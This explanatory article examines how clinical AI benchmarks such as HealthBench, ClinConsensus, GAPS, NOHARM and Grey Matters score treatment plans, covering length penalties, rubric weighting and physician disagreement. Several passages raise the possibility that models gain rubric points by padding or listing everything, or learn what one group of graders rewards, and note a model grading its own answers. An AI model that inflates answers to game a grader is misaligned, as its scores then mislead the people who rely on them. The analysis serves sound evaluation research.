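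OpenMFM's breakdown leaves 49 tasks unassigned. For the figures to add up, the clinician version would have had to average about 73 on those tasks, well above its score on any type in the table. That is possible, but the breakdown may contain an error.

Both versions beat the physicians on care consultations by about eight points (p = 0.025 for the clinician version). Across the whole test, among conversations from ordinary use, the clinician version scored 69.0 on typical ones and the physicians scored 55.7, but the two were statistically tied on difficult ones.

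The Becker's Physician Leadership article *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* points out that OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own models on it. GPT-5.4 also graded the answers, including its own. The selection of cases may instead have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, because physicians rated difficulty by how those models performed, and conversations they find hard may be easier for a competitor or a doctor. Other companies' models weren't far behind the base model. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8 and Grok 4.20 36.1.

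Training could also give OpenAI's models a less visible advantage. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes how physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, and how their feedback becomes rubrics that guide the company's researchers. A company that improves its models with one set of physicians' rubrics and tests them with another may be teaching the models what such physicians reward. Some of that will be good medicine, but finding out how much would require criteria written by doctors with no connection to OpenAI.

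### Do long answers collect points?

Each additional sentence in an answer is another chance to meet a positive criterion. Negative criteria are supposed to discourage padding, but they may seldom apply. *CLR-voyance*, a 2026 project on decisions about hospital patients, penalized unjustified confidence and unsupported aggressive treatment. It reports that GPT-5 triggered the rubrics' negative criteria only 1.79% of the time.

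OpenAI's answer is a direct penalty for length. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety and testing report that came out with that model in July, gives the rule:

adjusted score = raw score − rate × (characters − 2,000) / 500

The rate is 1.47 points for HealthBench Professional and 2.99 for the original HealthBench. It is 3.92 for HealthBench Hard, a selection of 1,000 difficult conversations, and 0.20 for HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that at least two physicians validated. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate. The models' prompts don't mention this length adjustment.

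GPT-5.4's answers on HealthBench Professional averaged 3,308 characters and had a raw score of 51.9. The penalty is 1.47 × 1,308 / 500 = 3.8 points, which gives the 48.1 in the table above. The next table shows how much the adjustment changes the scores of six OpenAI models. The GPT-6 Astra figures come from OpenAI's September 2026 system card for the model, which OpenAI corrected on September 22 after finding a mistake in the test settings.

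| Model | HealthBench: raw | HealthBench: characters | HealthBench: adjusted | Professional: raw | Professional: characters | Professional: adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 | 51.0 | 3,616 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 | 48.0 | 4,863 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 | 51.9 | 3,308 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 | 57.2 | 3,818 | 51.8 |
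| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 | 64.1 | 3,228 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 | 68.2 | 3,185 | 64.7 |

On the original HealthBench, GPT-5.1 has the best raw score but the worst length-adjusted score. Its answers were 2.4 times as long as GPT-6 Astra's, and the length penalty lowered its score by 13 points. Which of the two models is better depends on whether one accepts OpenAI's penalty rate. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-6 Astra leads with or without the penalty, so the improvement there can't be an effect of length.

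Some evidence suggests that HealthBench Professional's length penalty is set at about the right rate. OpenMFM reports that when GPT-5.4 went from low to medium verbosity, its answers grew by about 1,300 characters and gained 3.9 raw points. The penalty for 1,300 characters is 3.8 points, so the adjusted score barely changed.

Still, the rule counts characters regardless of content, so a warning that this woman's kidneys affect her dose lowers the score as much as reassurance of the same length. The rule also gives short answers a bonus, and without a limit, an almost empty reply would gain about 12 points on the original HealthBench.

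Doctors themselves disagree about how much an answer should cover. In the *CLR-voyance* project, a group of spine clinicians valued broad recommendations as a defence against missing something, while a group working on obesity thought the same tendency made the treatment too aggressive. No single length penalty would suit both. (The same question arises whenever a model lists every possible test or treatment for a patient.)

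The adjusted scores also suggest that the original HealthBench can measure little more progress in the best models. GPT-5 scored 57.7 and GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3, although they were released about a year apart. OpenAI says the test is approaching a "noise ceiling", where random variation and grading errors hide any further improvement. It recommends HealthBench Professional instead, because gains on that test better predicted gains on the company's unpublished tests.

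Progress before that was fast. In a 2025 chart, OpenAI reported raw HealthBench scores of 32.0 for GPT-4o, 59.8 for o3 and 67.2 for GPT-5 with reasoning. The GPT-5 score is four points above the model's raw score in the table, probably because OpenAI tested a different snapshot or setting. Small differences between published scores therefore mean little, even when the scores are for the same named model.

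GPT-6 Astra scored 95.5 on HealthBench Consensus but only 36.6 on HealthBench Hard. Most of the points it missed seem to lie outside the criteria that several physicians endorsed. Some of those points will be for things a good answer needs, but others may reflect one physician's preferences, since HealthBench's physicians often disagreed with each other.

### Thirty equal criteria and a threshold

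*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives every criterion the same weight. The benchmark has 2,500 Chinese cases from 36 specialties, each with 30 criteria that a response either meets or doesn't. Its 12 types of task include differential diagnosis, treatment planning, interpreting tests and follow-up, but also summarising records and educating patients, so an overall score again mixes clinical decisions with other work.

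Giving every criterion equal weight is a judgment that all are equally important, so a response loses as much for an unclear explanation as for a missing safety check. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and leave weighting the criteria and penalizing unsafe advice to future work.

Their main innovation is a threshold. A response that meets a few scattered criteria may be of no use to anyone, so it gets no credit until it meets at least 10 of the 30. From there, credit rises in equal steps. If s is the number of criteria met, the credit is (s − 9) / 21:

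| Criteria met | Ordinary accuracy | Credit with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 30% | 0% |
| 10 | 33% | 5% |
| 15 | 50% | 29% |
| 20 | 67% | 52% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% |

Eleven leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria. With the threshold, their scores were about 20 points lower, between 17.8% and 32.9%. The formula produces a gap of roughly that size for any model that meets about half the criteria, as the third row of the table shows, though Zheng and colleagues describe the difference as a persistent gap in coverage.

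The threshold can also favour an erratic model. A model that meets 20 criteria in one case and none in another averages 26%. One that meets 10 in each case averages 5%, although both met 20 in total and the second never gave an answer below the threshold. The steadier model might well be safer for patients.

Zheng and colleagues based the number 10 on how physicians scored. Physicians wrote answers to 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians graded them. The answers met an average of 10.19 criteria (34%), which Zheng and colleagues rounded to 10. The median was 9, so at least half of the physicians' answers would get no credit.

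All eleven models met a larger share of the criteria than the physicians did. The comparison is rough, because doctors graded the physicians' answers while GPT-5.1 graded the models', and most of the doctors in the project's pool for writing and scoring answers were residents. The physicians may have missed things that mattered, but much of the difference more likely arises because a doctor writes down what the patient needs and stops, while 30 criteria reward covering everything that might be relevant. This may also explain the specialists' score of 43.7 on HealthBench Professional.

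Case selection lowers the models' scores too. Zheng and colleagues discarded cases on which responses from three earlier models had met more than half of the criteria. The results therefore show how models compare on cases chosen to be hard, but provide little evidence of how often the models would give an ordinary patient a poor answer.

GPT-5.1 produces the main scores, but the researchers also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model that a hospital could run on its own computers, as a judge. They trained it on 52,209 decisions by physicians about whether a response met a criterion. They use it as a second opinion, partly because a judge trained on one benchmark's labels is a poor choice for that benchmark's official scores.

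### Criteria from a guideline

Another way to decide what matters is to take the criteria from published medical guidelines. *GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does this with an American guideline on non-small-cell lung cancer, the most common type of lung cancer. An AI agent searches the guideline and related evidence, writes a full answer to each question, and turns that answer into criteria with citations. The published set has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria, about 18 per question.

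The positive criteria fall into three tiers: must-have, should-have and nice-to-have. The negative ones describe errors, from near misses to critical errors that should never happen. Under GAPS, a response with a single critical error fails the whole question. If telling the breathless woman to take her husband's blood thinner counted as a critical error, the reply that scored 32% under HealthBench's formula would score zero.

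Of the 92 questions, 39 ask for facts and 29 for explanations. Only 24 ask what to do for a particular patient. Seventeen of those ask for a decision that the guideline or a major trial covers, such as the next step for a 55-year-old man with a small, partly solid lung nodule. The other seven describe patients for whom the evidence is thin or conflicting.

Those 24 were harder. GPT-5, the best of five models from 2025, averaged 0.72 out of 1 on facts, 0.70 on explanations, 0.68 on decisions and 0.45 on questions with uncertain evidence. Claude Opus 4's rate of critical errors rose from 3.3% on facts to 25% on the questions with uncertain evidence. Those seven questions have only about 16 critical-error criteria in total, so 25% is about four errors.

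Because the criteria stay fixed, the researchers could also change the question and check whether the answer got worse. When they added a false medical claim to the decision questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 0.62 to 0.33. Adding irrelevant details barely changed the score. For a doctor who has already settled on the wrong diagnosis, how the model handles a false claim matters more than its score on a case without one.

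Guidelines make criteria easier to trace and defend, since anyone who disagrees with a criterion can look up its source. They are least helpful in the cases that most require a doctor's judgment. For example, a guideline may recommend an anticoagulant for a lung clot but give little guidance when the patient also has a three-week-old wound. The uncertain questions in GAPS are meant to cover such situations, but to write criteria for them, the agent has to extrapolate from incomplete evidence, which is the same skill the models are being tested on.

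Automatically generated rubrics can also be unfair when the generator has access to the outcome of the case. In *CLR-voyance*, a few criteria quoted events from later in the patient's stay and could penalise a response that was reasonable given what was known at the time.

### 184 criteria and an inverted priority

*A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) tested whether models get the most important things right. Practising clinicians wrote five difficult scenarios, including a cardiac arrest during brain surgery and a burst aorta at a hospital without a vascular surgeon. For each scenario, a clinician drafted an ideal answer and broke it into criteria, weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). A second clinician reviewed the rubric, and clinicians made the final decision on every grade.

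Claude Opus 4.7 earned 47% of the available points on average, GPT-5.4 38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4 had been slightly ahead of Claude, but five scenarios are too few to rank models. The more striking result is the share of criteria that each model met at each weight:

| Weight | Criteria | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (trivial) | 10 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
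| 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 44 | 27.3% | 34.1% | 45.5% |
| 4 | 21 | 23.8% | 38.1% | 38.1% |
| 5 (critical) | 108 | 32.4% | 32.4% | 41.7% |

Ismail and colleagues call this an inversion of clinical priority, because the models did best on the least important criteria. No model met 55 of the 108 critical criteria. The models met every criterion for style and seven of the eight for following instructions, but fewer than half of those for reasoning and safety.

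The evidence for the inversion is weak, because only 11 criteria have a weight of 1 or 2. The other 173 have weights from 3 to 5, and scores don't decline consistently across that range. Gemini did slightly better on critical criteria than on the less important ones there. The selection of scenarios also contributes to the inversion. The researchers kept a scenario only if the three models averaged below 60%. Because critical criteria account for 70% of all the points, this rule favours scenarios in which models fail those criteria, and results on the ten trivial criteria hardly affect which scenarios are kept.

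In GAPS, by contrast, models met must-have criteria most often and nice-to-have criteria least often. GPT-5 met more than 80% of the must-haves on questions about facts and explanations. Although those questions were easier and the models older than in the 2026 study, the result makes it unlikely that models generally get trivial things right and important things wrong. The 2026 study better supports a narrower finding, that good models can miss decisive points in hard cases while writing well-organised answers.

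One scenario accounts for 33 of the 55 critical criteria that no model met. The patient is pregnant with twins and has severe asthma and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. Without this scenario, the share of critical criteria that no model met falls from 51% to 31%. A central criterion concerns labetalol, a blood pressure drug that can narrow the airways. The clinicians wanted the models to call asthma a relative contraindication, meaning a reason for caution, and to weigh the drug's benefits against its risks. All three models treated asthma as a reason not to use the drug.

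That answer is defensible, since the drug's US label lists bronchial asthma as a contraindication. Ismail and colleagues cite a study in which 18.5% of women with both conditions received intravenous labetalol during their hospital stay for the birth, which shows that some doctors accept the risk, but most of the women did not get the drug. The criterion may reward either better judgment or agreement with one specialist and a reviewer.

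Other criteria show the value of this kind of rubric more clearly. One patient had come into hospital with heart failure, and the level of BNP, a hormone that a strained heart releases, had since fallen from 1240 to 680. The fall was evidence against continuing fluid overload, but all three models kept the original diagnosis and didn't use the result. A grader judging a fluent answer by general impression could easily miss this omission, which a separate criterion makes visible.

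In the case of the burst aorta, the ideal answer says that staff should not attempt resuscitation if the patient's heart stops during the transfer to another hospital, because survival is so unlikely. None of the models made this clear. This criterion gives credit for advising against an intervention, which shows that a rubric can reward judgment as well as coverage. But the study's scoring has no negative points, so a model that recommended resuscitation would score the same on this criterion as one that never mentioned it.

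## How can a treatment plan be graded when several plans are acceptable?

A diagnosis usually has one right answer, which a biopsy or scan can confirm, but several treatment plans may be right for the same disease. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, give the example of a hospital patient whose scan happens to show a two-centimetre lump in the upper part of a lung, with a high chance of being cancer. The doctor might take a tissue sample at once if the patient is unlikely to come back, or wait for an appointment if the health system follows up reliably. A patient reluctant to have an invasive procedure could have a PET scan instead, and one who doesn't have long to live could just have the lump scanned from time to time. A grader can't choose between these plans if the case description mentions only the lump.

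*Watchful waiting*, or deliberately doing nothing for now, is also a management decision. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* notes that researchers have studied how to evaluate management much less than how to evaluate diagnosis.

Mistakes in a plan can also range from trivial to fatal, whether they are errors of omission, which leave out something the patient needs, or errors of commission, which add something the patient shouldn't have.

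### One plan, four verdicts

Suppose the scan has confirmed the clots in the breathless woman's lung, and a model writes this plan:

> Admit her to hospital and give oxygen. Start apixaban tablets tonight and continue them for three months. Test her for inherited clotting disorders and scan her whole body for hidden cancer.

Apixaban is an anticoagulant, so the plan treats the clot. But it doesn't mention her kidneys, the surgeon, a follow-up visit or the symptoms that mean she should return. The last two tests are hard to justify, because her operation already explains the clot. Suppose also that her own doctors chose heparin injections followed by warfarin, an older anticoagulant tablet.

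| Grading method | Verdict on the plan |
|---|---|
| Match to the recorded plan | Wrong, unless the grader accepts a different anticoagulant |
| Checklist of eight required elements, one point each | 4/8 (50%), for admission, oxygen, an anticoagulant and the length of treatment |
| Agreement with guidelines | Right about the drug and its duration, wrong about the clotting tests |
| The same checklist, minus one point for each needless test | 2/8 (25%) |

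Matching treats one hospital's choice as the standard, which may partly explain why models scored so low on treatment in MedR-Bench. The checklist accepts either drug but doesn't deduct points for the needless tests. Guidelines generally recommend drugs like apixaban over warfarin and advise against testing for inherited clotting disorders after a clot provoked by surgery. They are less helpful for the patient's wound, as they are for the uncertain cases in GAPS. The penalty does deduct points for the extra tests, but two of them lower the score as much as leaving out both the surgeon and the follow-up visit, a weighting many doctors would dispute.

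All four methods also depend on how much information the case includes about the patient. If this woman can't afford apixaban, warfarin might be the better choice.

### The Grey Matters cases

Goh and colleagues tried to write rubrics that accept several good plans. They adapted five cases from *Grey Matters*, a podcast series about medical decisions with no clear right answer. For each case, a panel of two generalists, two specialists and a member of the study team revised the rubric over several rounds, using a version of the Delphi method for reaching agreement among experts. The rubrics give points for every answer the panel considered reasonable, so a rubric can include more than any single patient needs, and Goh and colleagues warn that a score of 40% is neither a pass nor a fail.

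They used the cases in a randomised trial of 92 physicians, run between November 2023 and April 2024 and published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Half of the physicians could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the rest had only those references. Everyone had an hour to finish as many cases as they could. Physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% and the others 35.7%. After adjustment for differences between participants and cases, the gap was 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%.

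The physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case, which may have improved their answers. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that the rubrics didn't penalise wrong answers, and that the GPT-4 group may have scored higher simply by writing more. In a similar trial on diagnosis, GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by only two points, a result compatible with no benefit. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, an October 2026 review, cautions that the tasks or the scoring could explain the difference between the trials.

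Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, the *Science* paper discussed earlier, gave the same five cases to o1-preview, three times each. They compared its scores with those from the trial:

| Who answered | Median score |
|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 89% |
| GPT-4 | 42% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 41% |
| Physicians with conventional resources | 34% |

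An earlier version of the paper, then titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), reported 86% from one response per case.

### Does listing everything win?

allenlimd argues that the study's most quoted numbers, 89% and 34%, mostly measure how much an answer lists. One Grey Matters question asks about the work-up for a patient who has lost weight without trying. Its rubric has 22 items worth 19 points. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, and so does asking whether the patient has enough to eat. Needless tests lose no points. If each item is worth about a point, a physician who names only the five most useful steps gets roughly a quarter of the marks. Another question, about antibiotics, neither awards nor subtracts points for clearly wrong choices.

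The trial's conditions probably widened the gap. Physicians without GPT-4 averaged eleven and a half minutes per case and had to type everything themselves. According to allenlimd, o1-preview ran on its highest effort setting and could write up to 65,536 tokens (word fragments), enough for a short book.

But length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 can also produce long lists in seconds, and its median was only eight points above that of the unaided physicians. Part of o1-preview's lead over GPT-4 could come from better plans, and part from the marking, since different physicians graded the two models.

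A long list of tests can still score poorly if it omits the one the grader is looking for. The 2024 version of the paper includes a malnourished patient with confusion, whose doctors made progress by measuring the ammonia in her blood. o1-preview proposed 20 investigations, including a bone marrow biopsy but not an ammonia test, and its plan scored 0 out of 2. The even longer plan for the patient with Crohn's disease scored 1. In this part of the study, graders compared the model's tests with the recorded ones, so the two scores show how that method treats excess tests, not how the Grey Matters rubrics do.

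Brodeur and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply to this objection, but some of them later ran an experiment that bears on it. In that experiment, Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the opening words of three Grey Matters cases, along with the questions, and had their trained judge score the answers. On four of five questions, GPT-5 reached at least 80% of the maximum score after seeing 50 tokens (about 40 words) or fewer. On three, it needed no more than ten tokens. They suggest that the rubrics "may reward good guesses rather than true clinical reasoning", but also that the questions often contain the key clinical details.

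This supports the objection, since a plan written with so little knowledge of the patient can hardly be tailored to them. But the experiment used only five questions and didn't vary the length of the answers. A more direct test would limit a model's answers to the length of the physicians' and have the same graders mark both without knowing who wrote them.

### Scoring the harm a plan could do

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that grades plans by the harm that following them could cause. The benchmark, released in December 2025 and expanded in 2026, uses 100 questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists, with details changed to protect the patients, plus ten variants of each case.

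To build the rubrics, eight language models proposed both good and bad actions for each case. Physicians reduced these to 4,249 options, about 42 per case. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated each option from 1 to 9:

- From 7 to 9, the doctor should do it, and leaving it out is an error of omission.
- From 4 to 6, the balance of benefit and harm is uncertain.
- From 1 to 3, the doctor shouldn't do it, and recommending it is an error of commission.

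The further a rating is from 5, the more severe the harm. Ratings of 3 and 7 mean mild harm (weight 1), ratings of 2 and 8 mean moderate harm (weight 8), and ratings of 1 and 9 mean severe harm (weight 24). An error counts as severe only if all three raters say so. Uncertain actions have a weight of one third. Raters can also mark options as acceptable alternatives, such as two equally good antibiotics, so a model isn't penalised for choosing one over the other.

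Here is how the breathless woman's plan might fare, with invented ratings:

| Action | Rating | Weight | In the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start an anticoagulant (apixaban or heparin) | 9 | 24 | Yes |
| Admit her and give oxygen | 8 | 8 | Yes |
| Ask the surgeon about the wound | 8 | 8 | No |
| Arrange a follow-up visit | 7 | 1 | No |
| Test for inherited clotting disorders | 4 | 1/3 | Yes |
| Scan her whole body for cancer | 3 | 1 | Yes |

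Recall is the weighted share of appropriate actions that the plan includes, which is 32/41, or 78%, for this plan. Precision is the weighted share of the plan's listed actions that are appropriate, which is 32/33.3, or 96%. The final score, F1, is 86%. The checklist with penalties gave the same plan 25%, so two grading methods that both account for harm can still give very different scores.

Suppose the plan also includes a clot-dissolving drug. Doctors reserve these drugs for patients whose circulation is failing, and giving her one so soon after surgery could cause dangerous bleeding. If the drug is rated 1, precision falls to 56% and F1 to 65%, and the plan now has the potential for severe harm. The plain checklist score would still be 50%.

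NOHARM still penalizes needless tests very little, because raters considered only medical harm, not financial cost, and actions outside the listed options don't affect precision. The weights count severe harm as 24 times as bad as mild harm, but Wu and colleagues didn't estimate that ratio. They chose the weights partly because they gave a stable ranking of models.

A test of whether length drives the scores penalized long answers. The order of the models barely changed, with a rank correlation above 0.99. This suggests that length has little effect on how models compare with each other on this benchmark, but it doesn't settle whether length explains a model's lead over physicians on Grey Matters.

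In the 2026 results, Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search the medical literature before answering. The share of cases in which a system's plan could have caused severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any system's. If the worst system's errors followed the overall pattern, it missed a critical step in roughly half of the cases that required one.

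Some of these omissions may come from the grading. The LLM judge that matched responses to the options often counted a step as missing if the model had only implied it. Many omissions involved counselling or follow-up, which a doctor asking a narrow question might not expect in the answer.

A patient's preferences can make several plans acceptable, but a plan that follows them can still be dangerous. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer immunotherapy, but wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 cancelled the next dose and referred her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro went ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to dampen the reaction, citing her wishes and the lack of alternatives. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's plan as the weaker response.

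Wu and colleagues also had 101 generalist physicians write plans for these cases. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the physicians' scores, but they still did worse than leading models working alone, and they often left out appropriate steps that GPT-5.4 had suggested. If they had adopted all of its suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than the ones they actually wrote and higher than GPT-5.4's. Some of the omissions were probably mistakes, but others may have been deliberate, since a doctor may not think every reasonable step is worth taking.

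*IatroBench* (2026) reports separate harm scores for errors of omission and commission. All six models had higher average scores for omission than for commission. GPT-5.2 scored 1.13 for omission and 0.09 for commission, so a test of dangerous advice alone would have made it seem almost harmless. Claude Opus did the main scoring, but it was also one of the six models and had the lowest omission score, which is a good reason to use another judge.

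*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) uses a group of language models instead of physicians' annotations to score harm on seven dimensions. It also cites a simpler measure, the share of responses that are unsafe. Draelos and colleagues found that this share was between 5% and 13% for four older models answering 222 patient questions.

A rubric can also test for errors of commission without subtracting points, if the question proposes something dangerous. Suppose a doctor asks whether to give the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole to a patient who takes methotrexate for arthritis. Together, these drugs can stop the bone marrow from making enough blood cells. A response could earn one point for recognising the interaction and another for advising against the antibiotic, and a model that approved the prescription would get neither. This works well for known drug interactions. But it doesn't show whether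 the model would suggest a dangerous drug unprompted, and a model may learn that questions of this kind usually propose something dangerous.

### Doctorina against physicians and other models

Physicians can also give a whole plan one overall rating. In September 2026, Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues used such ratings to compare Doctorina, a commercial medical chatbot, with eight physicians and four general-purpose models (*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*). Six of the nine authors have ties to Doctorina, one as its co-founder and chief medical officer.

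The study used 150 invented primary care cases in Polish. Each participant questioned a simulated patient, played by OpenAI's o3, and then gave a diagnosis, a work-up and an initial treatment. Reviewing physicians compared the plans with references that three clinicians had approved, and rated the work-up and treatment from 1 (excellent) to 5 (very poor). The researchers converted the average rating to a score with the formula 100 × (5 − average) / 4, so an average rating of 2 ("good") gives a score of 75.

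| Participant (May–August 2026) | First diagnosis correct | Work-up score | Treatment score | Treatment poor or very poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 90.3 | 86.6 | 5.3% |
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 89.4 | 83.7 | 7.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 86.4 | 82.4 | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.7% | 80.5 | 73.2 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7% | 72.1 | 62.9 | 20.7% |
| Physicians | 57.0% | 66.9 | 61.2 | 26.3% |

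Doctorina beat the physicians by more than 22 points on both work-up and treatment, but had no clear advantage over the best general-purpose models in management. Claude Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Doctorina on both, though its only medical instruction was to pretend to be a doctor and consult a patient. In a second run, Doctorina scored 8.3 points below Opus on treatment, but still about 17 points above the physicians.

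The reviewers could see who or what had produced each plan. This matters a great deal because the grade is an overall impression and the company selling the product is behind the study. A separate group rated the four general-purpose models, and one reviewer handled 104 of the 150 cases, so small differences between those models and Doctorina mean little. The physicians had to complete 30 cases in about six hours without looking anything up.

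The rating scale may also favour long work-ups. The lowest work-up grade is for critical under-investigation, while inappropriate tests are mentioned only under "poor", one grade higher. A doctor who orders too few tests can therefore get a lower grade than a model that orders too many.

The study also found that a correct first diagnosis correlated only weakly with Doctorina's scores for work-up (0.24) and treatment (0.14). Inconsistent ratings would weaken these correlations, but so would the fact that different diseases can call for the same first steps. In 23 cases, Doctorina named the right disease but its work-up or treatment was rated below "good". In another 14, it named the wrong disease, but its work-up and treatment were both rated good or excellent.

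## How far do physicians agree when they grade the same response?

In the Doctorina study, a single reviewer graded the general-purpose models in most of the cases. A grade depends partly on the plan and partly on the reviewer, and the reviewer's influence can't be measured without a second grader. Disagreement between physicians also limits how closely an LLM judge can match their grades, since the judge can't agree with both when two physicians grade the same response differently.

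OpenAI had at least two physicians grade each of many HealthBench responses, and released the grades. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these grades, given by 186 physicians. Each grade records whether one response met one of 34 criteria. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 pairings of a response with a criterion.

The physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, but they would agree on about 65% by chance because they marked 77% of criteria as met. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.36. Other medical judgments also vary. In a study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall, but only 48% for atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer).

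### Strict graders, hard criteria and everything else

Verdicts vary between "met" and "not met", and a variance decomposition divides this variation among its possible sources. The examples in the table are invented.

| Source | Share of variation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The physician | 2.4% | One physician is stricter than the others about everything |
| The criterion | 15.8% | Most responses use plain language, but few ask about kidney function |
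| Everything else | 81.8% | One physician accepts "this could be serious" as a warning about a clot, and another doesn't |

The physician's share is small because it reflects only how strict or lenient each physician is overall. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points, so dropping a benchmark's harshest graders would do little to reduce disagreement.

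The criterion's share shows that models meet some criteria more often than others, not which criteria physicians disagree on. When Borgohain and Mariathas analysed disagreement itself, the criterion accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9% of it.

The remaining 81.8% of the variance includes real differences in quality between responses as well as disagreement between physicians, because Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no separate term for the response. They treat all of it as noise in the physicians' judgments. But even if all physicians agreed, verdicts would vary because some responses would warn the woman about a clot and others wouldn't. The disagreement rate gives a rough way to separate the two sources. For met/not-met verdicts, the variance within pairs of graders is half the rate at which pairs disagree, or about 0.11, out of a total variance of 0.18. Case-specific disagreement therefore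 makes up roughly 60% of all the variation, and differences between responses that graders agree on make up a little over 20%.

That 60% is still by far the largest part, and it could have two causes. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein distinguish pattern noise, a person's own stable reaction to particular cases, from occasion noise, which makes the same person judge the same case differently on another day. A surgeon who always worries about this woman's wound would add pattern noise, and a tired grader who overlooks a sentence would add occasion noise. HealthBench's data can't separate the two because no physician graded the same case twice. Occasion noise could be large, since pathologists in another study who re-examined biopsies with atypia repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

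### Middling responses and missing details

Physicians must grade a criterion as met or not met, even when a response partly meets it. Suppose the criterion is that the response tells the breathless woman to go to an emergency department now. A reply that does so passes, and one that recommends a few days' rest fails. "See a doctor today" falls in between, so one physician may pass it and another may fail it.

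The HealthBench grades fit this explanation. Disagreement was 1.9% where more than 94% of verdicts were "met" and 38.5% where fewer than half were. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because a case that splits its graders evenly is disputed by definition. The pattern was weaker but still present when Borgohain and Mariathas estimated a response's quality without using the verdict in question. In their fitted curve, disagreement falls for both the best and the worst responses. There is less evidence that physicians agree about bad responses, though, because the group with 38.5% disagreement includes everything from hopeless responses to nearly acceptable ones.

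Physicians' standards also differ enough to change which response ranks higher. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) used different clinicians' rubrics to rank the same outputs from Hyperscribe, an AI system that writes clinical notes. The median correlation between the rankings from two clinicians' rubrics was 0.47 to 0.57 in the first four experiments, where 1 means identical rankings. It was 0.38 to 0.43 in the last three, after the notes had improved and most scores were near the maximum. Physicians' rubrics may therefore become less useful for comparing models as the models improve.

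Missing information had a clearer effect. A separate group of physicians had labelled some HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty in them:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing details or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing or ambiguous information multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while real medical uncertainty left them unchanged. This is probably because graders fill in missing details differently. If a woman writes only that she gets out of breath on the stairs, one physician may picture a patient just out of surgery and expect the response to send her to the emergency department. Another may picture someone unfit and accept a routine appointment. But if she asks how long to take an anticoagulant and the evidence is mixed, both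 can agree that a good response should tell her so.

This comparison is observational and doesn't adjust for differences between the criteria. Physicians may find it harder to judge whether a model asked the right follow-up question than whether it gave the right dose. The type of uncertainty also explains only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so most of that variation has some other cause.

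### What would make grades steadier?

These data best support fuller cases as a way to reduce disagreement. If adding the missing details lowered disagreement in the third group to the level of the first, the rate across all three groups would fall from 19% to 13%, removing almost a third of the disputes. This assumes that the missing details cause the disagreement. Fuller cases would also make it harder to measure whether a model notices missing details and asks about them, a clinical skill that HealthBench deliberately tests. A benchmark could instead keep the patient's message short and tell the graders which possibilities a good response should cover.

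The HealthBench data are weak evidence that clearer criteria would make physicians agree more. Physicians disagreed somewhat more when a criterion called for a value judgment, but this and the other features in the analysis together explained only 1.2% of the variation in disagreement. However, all 34 criteria come from one project, so the data can't show how a thorough rewrite of the criteria would affect agreement.

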